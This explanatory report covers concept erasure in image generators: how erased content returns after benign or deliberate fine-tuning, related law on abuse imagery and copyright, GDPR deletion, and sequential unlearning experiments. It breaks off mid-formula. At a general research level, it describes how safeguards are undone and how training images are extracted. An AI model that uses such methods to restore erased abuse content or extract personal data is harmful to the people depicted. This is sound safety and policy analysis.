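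The evidence on erased concepts returning by accident comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Tae, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Concept Score Relearning* (September 2026) that erased concepts also return on the transformer-based FLUX.1-dev when someone deliberately trains the model to restore them. This shows that changing the architecture doesn't make erasure permanent, but the paper doesn't report how often harmless fine-tuning brings concepts back on FLUX.

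## Why does reversible erasure matter for safety?

Developers cannot control what people do with an image generator after releasing its weights. Suppose a company wants to release a generator that does not produce sexual or violent images. Any user could delete a filter, so the company erases these concepts from the weights. It tests the model, finds no unsafe images and releases it. A clothing shop then fine-tunes the model on photographs of people wearing its products. This training weakens the erasure, but the shop has no reason to suspect that and checks only whether the clothes look right. It then builds the model into an app for its customers, or uploads it to a sharing site where others train it further, although nobody has tested the model's safety since the original release.

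The best evidence is for the effect of fine-tuning. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading methods for removing unsafe content largely stopped working after fine-tuning on entirely benign images, which agrees with the resurgence that Suriyakumar and colleagues measured. The rest of the scenario is plausible but less well documented. The researchers did both the erasing and the fine-tuning in these studies, so the results can't show how many businesses build on erased models, how often they retest them, or whether anyone has yet restored unsafe content by accident.

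### Accident, intent and hosted training

An honest user, such as the clothing shop, does not want the erased content and would welcome help avoiding it. Erasure that survives ordinary fine-tuning would solve the problem, but simpler measures might also work. The developer could publish a list of the erased concepts, with test prompts for users to run after training. A filter would also help, because a shop that doesn't want explicit images in its app has good reason to keep it. The filter would catch some images that the test prompts miss, since erased objects occasionally appear in response to unrelated prompts.

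Someone who wants the erased content will ignore warnings and delete filters. The developer can try to make restoration slow, expensive or damaging to the rest of the model, while sharing sites and the police can act against the results. An erasure method that prevents most accidental restoration may still fail against deliberate attempts, as UCE did. A developer who advertises durable erasure should say whether the tests involved harmless training, deliberate restoration or both.

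A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' pictures and keeps the weights on its own servers depends less on permanent erasure than a developer of open-weight models does. It can inspect the training pictures, test each new model, filter the output and close abusive accounts. It needs to test the model after each round of training as well as inspect the pictures, because even harmless pictures can weaken an erasure. If it lets customers download the resulting model, it loses most of these controls.

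### The scale of sharing and abuse

People fine-tune and share image models on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the metadata of publicly downloadable models on Hugging Face and Civitai. It identified nearly 35,000 variants fine-tuned to depict an identifiable person, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the variants, and they ranged from celebrities to social media users with small followings. Many variants had tags such as "porn" or "nude", although both sites' terms forbid sexual images made without consent.

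The study covers only public models of real people, so it leaves out privately shared models and those fine-tuned for other purposes. It is evidence of how widely people share fine-tuned models, but not of resurgence. The makers of these variants deliberately trained a person's likeness into a model. Erasing a celebrity's name from the original model would not protect a private individual whom the model had never depicted. Erasing nudity could limit what the variants produce, as long as adding a face did not bring the nudity back.

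In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues expected the policy to remove all 35,000 models in their analysis from the site, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The most serious concern is child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds such imagery online and works to have it removed, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the total includes all of those videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, though offenders may not have made fewer, because the IWF counts only what its analysts find. The analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in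 the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they assessed.

The Internet Watch Foundation received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. These cases include ordinary image editing as well as AI, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

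None of these counts shows which generators offenders used or whether a developer had erased anything from them. There is more direct evidence that offenders fine-tune models on purpose. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who adapt off-the-shelf models to produce abuse imagery and sell the adapted models to others. It also reports that the IWF found a webpage linking to adapted models that depicted 128 named victims. Accidental resurgence has no comparable record as a source of abuse imagery, and for now researchers infer the risk from experiments.

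### What the law asks of model makers

From 2 December 2026, the European Union will ban certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. For adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

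A company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to generate such material. It can also break the ban with a general-purpose generator if two conditions hold:

- The prohibited output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

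An organisation that uses the system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make such material. The regulation's preamble explicitly excludes accidental generation.

The preamble gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. It doesn't mention concept erasure, but the list isn't exhaustive. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must account for foreseeable ways to get around them "without significant technical modification". When someone gets around a safeguard, the company must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, such as open-source release.

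The regulation's new definitions do not make clear whether fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification". It might be, because it changes the model's weights. However, it is also one of the most common things people do with an open-weight image model, and as few as 20 training steps brought back some of the celebrities that MACE had erased. If a developer's erasure of sexual content failed as easily, the developer would struggle to argue that restoring it had taken significant work. But if regulators treat all fine-tuning as significant, a developer could comply with an erasure that lasts only until someone first fine-tunes the model.

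The ban also leaves out much of the content that researchers try to erase, including violence, hate, self-harm and nude images of adults who are not identifiable people. A model could regain the ability to produce all of these without breaching the new rules.

The Council of the EU and the European Parliament added the ban to a proposal in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban through the wrong process. EDRi also objects that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. That gap matters for a model that people outside the EU can download and adapt.

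British law focuses on people who make or adapt tools for abuse. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply something for use in creating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The UK government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose. The section did not take effect when the Act became law, and the official online text still marks it as "prospective", with no start date.

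People who possess or supply such a generator have a defence if they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. People who make or adapt one do not have this defence, but they commit an offence only if what they make or adapt is "for use" in creating abuse images. A clothing shop that unknowingly weakens an erasure would therefore probably not commit the offence. A website that stores a user's model is exempt if it did not know what the model was and removes it promptly on finding out. The exemption covers only storage, so a company that trains models for its customers could not rely on it for the training.

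A separate offence in the same Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, bans making, adapting or supplying "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of real people. According to two ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the test is whether a reasonable person would consider the tool to be made or supplied for that use. An ordinary image model would be unlikely to meet this test if its developer had tried to erase nudity from it. The law firm Lawtons expected the Act's new image offences to take effect on 29 June 2026.

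The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require developers to make a generator's safeguards last.

### Who should be responsible after fine-tuning?

Suriyakumar and colleagues ask, but do not resolve, whether a developer must erase a concept permanently or whether responsibility passes to a user who brings it back, perhaps unintentionally.

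The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for accidents. It knows which concepts it erased and how, while the clothing shop may not know about the erasure. The developer also usually has more money and expertise than the people who download its model, and one improvement to the original model can protect every version that others build from it.

But developers do not yet know how to guarantee permanent erasure, because they cannot test every set of pictures that someone might train the model on. A strict duty to erase permanently could therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of any model that had ever learned the content. Some people might welcome that, but it is a much broader policy than a rule about erasure methods. If the duty applied only to developers who claimed to have erased something, it could discourage them from trying.

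The person who fine-tunes the model made the last change and chose how to use the result, so it is reasonable to expect some checking from them. Placing the whole duty on them has a different problem, because checking for the worst content may itself be illegal. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* explains that developers could not test whether their models produced child abuse imagery, because creating or possessing it is a crime. The new Act allows a minister to authorise organisations to hold abuse-image generators for testing, but a small company is unlikely to be one of them. The EU's preamble treats testing for compliance as legitimate where national law provides a defence.

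Sharing the duty among developers, users and hosting companies is more practical. Developers should fine-tune their own erased models on a range of ordinary pictures before release, test them again and publish the results. Honest users can then run the developers' checks, and hosting companies can test each model they train. People who deliberately restore illegal content should be criminally liable. Suriyakumar and colleagues also call for tools to help developers anticipate when resurgence is likely.

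The IWF wants the UK government to require companies to evaluate and safeguard models before release. In a survey of 2,204 UK adults that it published in March 2026, 82% supported regulation to make AI systems safe by design. Testing only the released weights would miss erased concepts that return after further training, so a mandatory evaluation would need to include that training.

### Can determined users restore the content anyway?

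One objection is that lasting erasure would not stop a determined offender, because even a model that was never trained on the content could learn it from new images. The UK government's factsheet reports that offenders already train models on abuse imagery.

The objection is correct about what erasure can prevent, but it doesn't apply to accidents. The clothing shop isn't trying to defeat the erasure. If the erasure survives the shop's training, it fully protects the shop and its customers, even if someone else can restore the same content on purpose.

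Lasting erasure can also deter some deliberate misuse. If the model has kept nothing of the content, a person who wants it back needs suitable images, time and some skill. For child abuse material, collecting those images is already a crime and creates evidence for the police. The extra effort may put off people with a passing interest, though probably not committed offenders. Erasure studies measure training steps and success rates, not how people respond to this effort, so the size of the deterrent effect is unknown.

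Sharing further limits how much lasting erasure deters misuse. The extra work of restoring erased content deters only the people who have to do it, and one person can train a model that hundreds download, as happened with the deepfake models on Civitai. Lasting erasure is therefore most useful against deliberate misuse when sharing sites also remove the adapted models quickly.

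## Why does reversible erasure matter for copyright?

A film studio can make a copyright complaint that an image generator produces pictures that copy its characters, or that the model's weights themselves contain copies of its work. Stopping the pictures from appearing may resolve the first complaint, but only removing the information from the weights would resolve the second, because a copy may remain there even if no prompt can retrieve it.

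Developers and researchers mostly judge concept erasure by its effect on outputs. In experiments by Suriyakumar and colleagues, Iron Man returned to a model he had been erased from after they trained it on other pictures. If an erased character returns this way, the model must have kept something that helps it draw the character. Courts have not agreed on whether such retained information is a copy.

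The answer matters most for open-weight models, because a company that publishes weights also distributes whatever copies they contain.

### Removing information and suppressing output

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that "unlearning" covers two different goals. Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the model's parameters, most straightforwardly by deleting the data and training a new model. Suppression means making certain content less likely to appear in the outputs, either with a filter or by modifying the trained model.

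Under this classification, ESD, UCE and MACE are suppression methods, even though they change the weights. The edited model has already learned from the unwanted images, and the edit isn't guaranteed to cancel their influence. Bogen and colleagues think such methods are closer to alignment, the further training that steers a model's behaviour, than to forgetting.

Removing images from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will stop generating similar ones either. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, but it contains personal photographs of him, such as ones taken at Disney World. When prompted with his name, the model can draw a figure that a court might find "substantially similar" to the character, which is the US test for infringement.

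Removal also requires someone to decide what to delete. A developer could delete every official picture of Spider-Man but leave in photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, from which the model could still learn the character. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form would probably prevent this, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes.

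Suppression has a different problem in that no program can calculate substantial similarity. Judges compare particular works, and a colour scheme that matters in one comparison may be irrelevant in another. US law also permits some copying as "fair use", for instance in a parody. Whether a use is fair depends on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, and the generator has no information about either. Erasing Spider-Man therefore blocks lawful parodies along with unlawful copies, and may worsen images of other superheroes with similar costumes. A further drawback of filters is that they have to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so the company's system still holds information about him even if the generator does not.

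Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose solution and doubt that it will ever deliver full legal compliance. Their argument is persuasive against anyone who promises compliance, but weaker against a developer who offers erasure as one reasonable precaution among several. They accept that courts might find suppression adequate if convinced by the test results. They also suggest that the law may treat information differently if only unusual or hostile use exposes it, but fine-tuning a downloaded model on new characters is neither unusual nor hostile.

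### Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court of England and Wales ruled in a case about Stable Diffusion on 4 November 2025. Getty Images, a stock photo agency, had accused Stability AI of taking 12 million images from Getty's website to train the model. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

Getty also gave up its claim about outputs. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty said it no longer needed an injunction because Stability had agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained about. Mondaq doubts that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory. The agreement did not change the weights, and someone running a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion could presumably still use the same prompts.

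The remaining copyright claim concerned "secondary infringement", which includes importing an infringing copy into the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under this law, but she rejected the claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI*, she reasoned that exposure to the images altered the weights during training, but that the weights only learned patterns and features and never stored the images' visual information. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* quotes her finding that the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)".

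That finding is limited by what Getty argued. As William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK, and did not claim that the model stored its photographs. A claimant who could show that a generator had memorised particular photographs would have a different case.

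Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports another finding that should worry developers of open-weight models. The judge found that offering the weights for download in the UK, where people then downloaded them, amounted to importation. Stability also knew, or had reason to know, the relevant facts. It escaped liability for secondary infringement only because the weights were not an infringing copy.

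Getty received permission to appeal on this point on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports a Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, lists the appeal as pending.

Resurgence may have little effect on liability, whichever side wins. If learned patterns are not copies, a developer does not need to remove them to avoid this kind of liability. If Getty's argument succeeds, liability depends on how Stability made the weights, which later erasure can't change.

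### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the Getty ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided that a model's weights can contain copies. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The judgment, published as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns the language models behind versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT. The court issued one injunction against copying the lyrics in the models and another against copying them in the outputs.

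The court drew its conclusion from the chatbot's outputs. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, with web search turned off. It reproduced recognisable lyrics, though with some invented passages. The court found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

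OpenAI replied that a user can provoke almost any output. To prove it, the company wrote a puzzle with 13 questions, whose one-word answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the puzzle helped GEMA, because it showed how much steering a user needs when the words do not come from memorised lyrics, and GEMA's short questions had contained no such steering.

Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical help. The court compared the models with an MP3 file, which is a copy of a recording even though compression discards part of the sound. It also compared them with a type of JPEG image that scatters its information through the file. GEMA therefore did not have to identify which weights held which lyrics. OpenAI said the parameters reflected relationships and patterns learned from the whole training set,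 but the court considered this irrelevant as long as the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form.

The court remarked in its judgment that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. An erasure that blocks ordinary prompts but leaves the work recoverable could therefore leave an unlawful copy in place.

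This remark deserves limited weight. The court did not need it, because simple prompts had been enough to retrieve the lyrics, and it cited a legal commentary that takes the opposite view. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters rather than just reading them, so another court would still have to decide whether a work that appears only after further training was already in the original model.

The judgment also limits how far developers can rely on an EU exception that lets people copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing them automatically to extract information. The court held that this exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not works that remain memorised in the model. It added that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works. A developer would therefore benefit far more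 from a method that reliably removed memorised works than from one that hid them.

The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Munich Regional Court declined to put questions to the EU's Court of Justice, where a Hungarian case, C-250/25, had already raised similar issues.

The English and German judgments conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA claimed that the models stored the lyrics and had outputs to support this, whereas Getty made no such claim about its photographs. A court can also check lyrics word by word, while two pictures can share a subject without sharing any protected detail. The courts still disagree about learned patterns, which the English judge treated as an alternative to storing a work and the German court treated as a possible way of storing it.

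### The position in the United States

In *Andersen v Stability AI*, a group of artists sued the companies behind several image generators in a federal court in California. Judge William Orrick allowed their main copyright claims to proceed in August 2024. The artists argued, among other things, that Stable Diffusion contains their works, so distributing the model distributes the works. Orrick allowed this theory to proceed even if the works existed in the model only as mathematical representations. He was deciding only whether the claims were plausible, and the artists would still have to prove that the model contained their art.

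The film studios' lawsuits against Midjourney focus more on outputs. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Their complaints include examples of the generator producing their characters from simple prompts. Midjourney runs its generator as an online service, so filters or erasure could stop many of those pictures. The studios also object to the copying of their works for training, and editing the model later can't undo that copying.

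The US Copyright Office took a middle position on weights in its report on generative AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. The Office said that whether weights count as copies depends on whether the model has retained or memorised substantial protected expression from the works. It also said that safeguards against infringing outputs can support a developer's fair use defence. The Office's opinion does not bind the courts.

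Bogen and colleagues note that, by the time they wrote, US courts had rejected the broad claims that generative models and all their outputs are "derivative works". An argument about memorised expression is narrower, because it concerns particular works and depends on evidence about each one. Resurgence experiments might support this narrower argument.

### From a returned concept to a stored copy

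Does the return of an erased concept show that the model stored a copy? It depends on what returned.

The copyright concern is weakest for an artist's style, because copyright protects particular original works, not the ideas in them, and generally does not protect a style as such. A model can also rebuild a style from general features. If Van Gogh's style returns after fine-tuning, the model may be combining thick brushstrokes, swirling lines and strong yellows that it learned from many painters. Van Gogh died in 1890 and his paintings are out of copyright, so the field's favourite test of style erasure involves no infringement. If a living illustrator's style returned in the same test, this would show that her style had survived the erasure, but not that the model contained any of her drawings.

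A memorised image is much stronger evidence. Bogen and colleagues point out that generative models memorise some of their training data almost exactly. Suppose a generator reproduces a particular news photograph and the developer erases it. Someone then fine-tunes the model on unrelated pictures, and the photograph returns with the same pose, background, shadows and cropping. The new pictures can't have supplied those details, and chance is very unlikely to have produced them. This would be the visual equivalent of GEMA's evidence about lyrics.

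The experiments on harmless fine-tuning do not show whether a model has stored a particular picture of Brad Pitt or has a general ability to draw him, because a classifier that recognises him will do so in both a memorised photograph and an entirely new portrait.

Characters fall in between, because copyright can protect a character's distinctive appearance across many pictures. Suppose a developer erases Iron Man from an open-weight model, but the model draws him again after a customer fine-tunes it on Gandalf and SpongeBob. Suppose the studio that owns the character then sues the developer.

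The studio could have a strong complaint about the pictures, because a figure with the red and gold armour, faceplate and glowing chest may be substantially similar to the character even if it matches no single frame of a film. It is less clear who is responsible. LG München I held OpenAI liable for outputs that simple prompts produced, but accepted that a user who provokes an output might be responsible for it instead. The customer in this example did not try to provoke these outputs, but did change the model and now runs it.

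The complaint about the weights is harder to prove. The studio can point to Iron Man's return as evidence that useful information survived the erasure. The developer could answer that this information came from fan art, toys and photographs of people in costume rather than the studio's own images. CommonCanvas shows that a model can learn a character this way. But a toy or a costume also copies the studio's design. The developer's answer would undermine a claim that the model had memorised a particular film still, but it would leave open a claim that the weights contain the character's protected design. The German court's reasoning gives some support to that second claim, and the High Court's gives very little.

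An expert could compare the erased model with the never-trained baseline by training a second model without any pictures of Iron Man, fine-tuning it on the same pictures of Gandalf and SpongeBob, and giving both models the same prompts. If only the erased model drew Iron Man, general knowledge of armour and superheroes would be a poor explanation for his return. If both models drew him, his return would not show that the erased model had kept anything specific about him.

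Bogen and colleagues warn against using retrained models in this way to settle what caused an infringing output. It is very hard to be sure that no copy or imitation of the work remains in the training data, and because training involves randomness, two models trained on the same data can produce noticeably different pictures. Training several baselines would reduce the effect of randomness, but it would be very expensive and would not uncover hidden copies. Even a clean result would concern only the character. To show that the model had memorised a particular frame, the studio would have to compare the model's outputs with actual frames.

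Conversely, a developer cannot treat a character's failure to return after erasure as proof that the weights contain no copy, because it is the result of only one kind of test. Iron Man did not return after erasure with UCE, but UCE edits only a small part of the model, and other researchers have deliberately restored objects that it had erased.

### Unlearning as a remedy

None of these rulings orders a developer to make a model unlearn anything. The closest to an accepted remedy is the prompt blocking in the Getty case, a very limited form of suppression. Getty treated the blocking as enough to drop a claim about outputs, and no court assessed how well it worked.

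In the German case, the court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI asked for six months to comply. The court refused, because the company had known about the infringement since GEMA's warning letter of November 2024 and, by its own account, needed only six months to train a new model. The court also noted that OpenAI could buy a licence. Under an injunction like this one, a developer who tried unlearning instead of retraining or buying a licence would be taking a risk, because lyrics that later resurfaced could be evidence that the model had contained a copy all along.

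US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing articles, and some legal scholars think this power could extend to a whole model. Erasing only the disputed works would harm the developer and its users far less. Before accepting that alternative, a judge would need to know whether the order concerned outputs or copies in the weights. A filter and regular testing might be enough for a hosted service if the order concerned outputs. If it concerned copies in an open-weight model, the judge would need evidence that the works stay erased after ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to recover them.

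Even then, the order would mainly affect future downloads, since a developer can't alter the copies that people already have.

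## What does a right to deletion require when requests keep arriving?

Suppose a woman discovers that a developer trained an image generator on photographs from her old blog. The model never learned her name, so prompting it with her name doesn't produce her likeness, and an unlearning method that redirects names can't help her. She objects to the use of those particular photographs, and wants the developer to delete them and provide a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them.

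Researchers call this data-point unlearning because it targets individual training examples instead of a concept. A model can forget her photographs and still draw women on beaches, which it learned from thousands of other pictures. Concept erasure is a poor tool even for someone famous. If an actor objects to one leaked photograph, erasing his name would also affect all the other pictures of him, which he may be happy with, and a different caption might still retrieve the leaked one.

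Privacy requests also keep coming for as long as a model is in use. A developer who grants them by unlearning trains the same model further each time, and further training brought erased concepts back in the fine-tuning experiments.

### When the weights count as personal data

The EU's main privacy law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 17 gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data "without undue delay". According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, the grounds include unlawful processing and the withdrawal of consent where the organisation has no other lawful basis for processing the data. ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject* notes exceptions for legal obligations,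 the public interest and free expression. An organisation normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

The woman's photographs are personal data if she is identifiable in them. Deleting the files from a training set is simple, but it is harder to say whether her right to deletion extends to the model's weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, addressed this question in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* rejects the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a different mathematical form from which someone can still extract the information.

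Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model, given the cost, time and available technology. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB also notes that measures applied to outputs may not stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting data.

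This test is hard for open-weight generators to pass. People fine-tune them so often that a regulator would have good reason to count fine-tuning as a means "reasonably likely" to be used. If ordinary fine-tuning brings back a photograph that the developer had suppressed, the developer's claim that the model is anonymous looks weak. Some models fail the test because they are designed to reproduce a specific person's likeness or voice. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice, and the same reasoning would presumably cover the thousands of shared image models each trained to depict a particular woman.

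If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. But the developer has to prove this with documentation and tests, and the EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. EDPB staff said in an April 2025 presentation that "the bar is high" for anonymising a model (EDPB, 2025).

If a developer has broken the law, a regulator can impose a fine, restrict processing for a time or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. That partly depends on whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. Regulators can order erasure even if nobody has requested it.

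The EDPB includes unlearning in its lists of mitigating measures, but those lists do not make it a recognised way to comply with Article 17. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report memorised data, then reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques to address it. It also mentions techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". Such measures can help a developer argue that its interest in using the data outweighs the harm to individuals, but the EDPB cautions that they are separate from what the law already requires.

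European regulators have since worked on both erasure and anonymity. The EDPB (2026) annual report describes a coordinated enforcement action on the right to erasure, launched in March 2025, and an event on anonymisation that December. *EDPB identifies challenges hindering the full implementation of the right to erasure*, the February 2026 announcement of the results carried by Europrivacy, describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights. The Board was speeding up its guidelines on anonymisation in spring 2026, according to a notice that Europrivacy (2026) republished. Those guidelines could matter more for generators than the enforcement report, because the 2024 Opinion still refers regulators to anonymisation criteria from 2014.

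### Which pictures a model has memorised

A diffusion model memorises some of its training images, though not all, well enough that people can retrieve them. The best-known demonstration is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images from each. They looked for captions that repeatedly produced almost the same image, and found about 100 near-copies of training images, including photographs of recognisable people.

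That is a very small share, even of the images most likely to be memorised. The risk is probably much lower for a photograph that appeared once on a small blog. But the count is a minimum, because the search could find only images that the model reproduced from their own captions, and someone with the model's weights could search in other ways.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it. Ryan Webster, in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), recovered training images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. The paper predates generators such as FLUX and gives no memorisation rate for them, so a developer would have to measure memorisation in its own model.

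### Three hundred deletions in a row

Researchers usually test data-point unlearning by deleting a picture and checking the model straight away. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) examines what happens to that picture as the developer deletes more.

They used a diffusion model that generates faces without prompts, trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs. They deleted 300 of the photographs, 1% of the data, one after another from the same model. Before starting, they removed all 300 from the retain set so that no later round of training would use a deleted photograph.

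To test whether the model had forgotten a photograph, they added a moderate amount of noise to it, had the model remove the noise, and measured the result's similarity to the original with a copy-detection program. They treated a score of 0.7 or more as memorised. Let $s_i(\theta_j)$ be the score for photograph $i$ after $j$ deletions. After $K$ deletions, the reappearance rate is

$$R=\frac{\#\{i:\ s_i(\theta_i)<0.7\ \text{ and }\ s_i(\theta_K)\ge 0.7\}}{\#\{i:\ s_i(\theta_i)<0.7\}} ,$$

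the share of successfully deleted photographs that the final model can reproduce again.

Kim and colleagues compared five existing methods with their own, called LASTING. SISS raises the model's error on the unwanted photograph while training normally on retained ones. ReTrack steers the model towards similar retained photographs, and Prompt-Free towards an edited version of the deleted one. FU treats deletion as a constrained optimisation problem. EraseDiff had allowed erased celebrities to return after harmless fine-tuning. The table gives the reappearance rate as deletion requests accumulated and the final FID, averaged over three runs.

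| Method | 50 deletions | 100 | 200 | 300 | FID after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 7.9% | 21.8 |
| FU | 0.7% | 3.3% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 33.4 |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 3.3% | 10.2% | 49.8% | 28.3 |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 24.7% | 44.2% | 52.3% | 21.9 |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 26.2% | 52.0% | 53.9% | 135.0 |
| LASTING | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 23.1 |

ReTrack's results should worry a developer most, because a short trial would not have predicted them. After 100 deletions, ReTrack looked nearly as reliable as SISS, but after 300, half of the deleted photographs had reappeared.

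FU's and SISS's results also varied widely around their averages. FU's rate after 300 deletions had a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points across runs. When Kim and colleagues chose different sets of 200 photographs, SISS's rate ranged from 5.5% to 20.5%, while LASTING's ranged from 1.0% to 2.5%.

It is less certain how much of this is memorisation of particular photographs. The test starts from a noisy version of the deleted picture, which still contains much of the face, so a model that had become better at restoring faces in general would score higher without having memorised anything. With more noise added, so that the model had to supply more of the picture itself, EraseDiff's rate fell from 60% to 17% and FU's from 37% to 6%. The other rates fell far less, from 9% to 6% for SISS and from 2.9% to 2.6% for LASTING. The comparison does not include a model that was never trained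 on the deleted pictures, which would show how well a model restores faces it was not trained on. The high rates for EraseDiff and FU therefore probably overestimate memorisation, though LASTING had the lowest rate at both noise levels.

### How LASTING deletes a photograph

Deleting each photograph more forcefully does not make the deletion last. Kim and colleagues gave SISS about as much computing time as LASTING uses. SISS then had the best results of all immediately after each deletion, but 31% of the photographs had returned by the end of the sequence, compared with 10% in a single run with the usual settings.

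Their explanation is that after a deletion the model denoises the exact photograph badly but may still denoise a nearly identical picture well. They searched for such pictures by changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, and recorded how far the model's error could fall. Photographs with a larger fall were more likely to return. Given one photograph that returned and one that stayed deleted, this measure ranks them correctly 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes it a useful warning sign, but far from a reliable way to predict whether any one person's picture will return.

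LASTING uses the same search as part of the deletion. For a photograph $a$, it looks for a small change $\delta$ that lowers the denoising loss $L$, by repeating the step

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big[\delta-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(a+\delta)\big] ,$$

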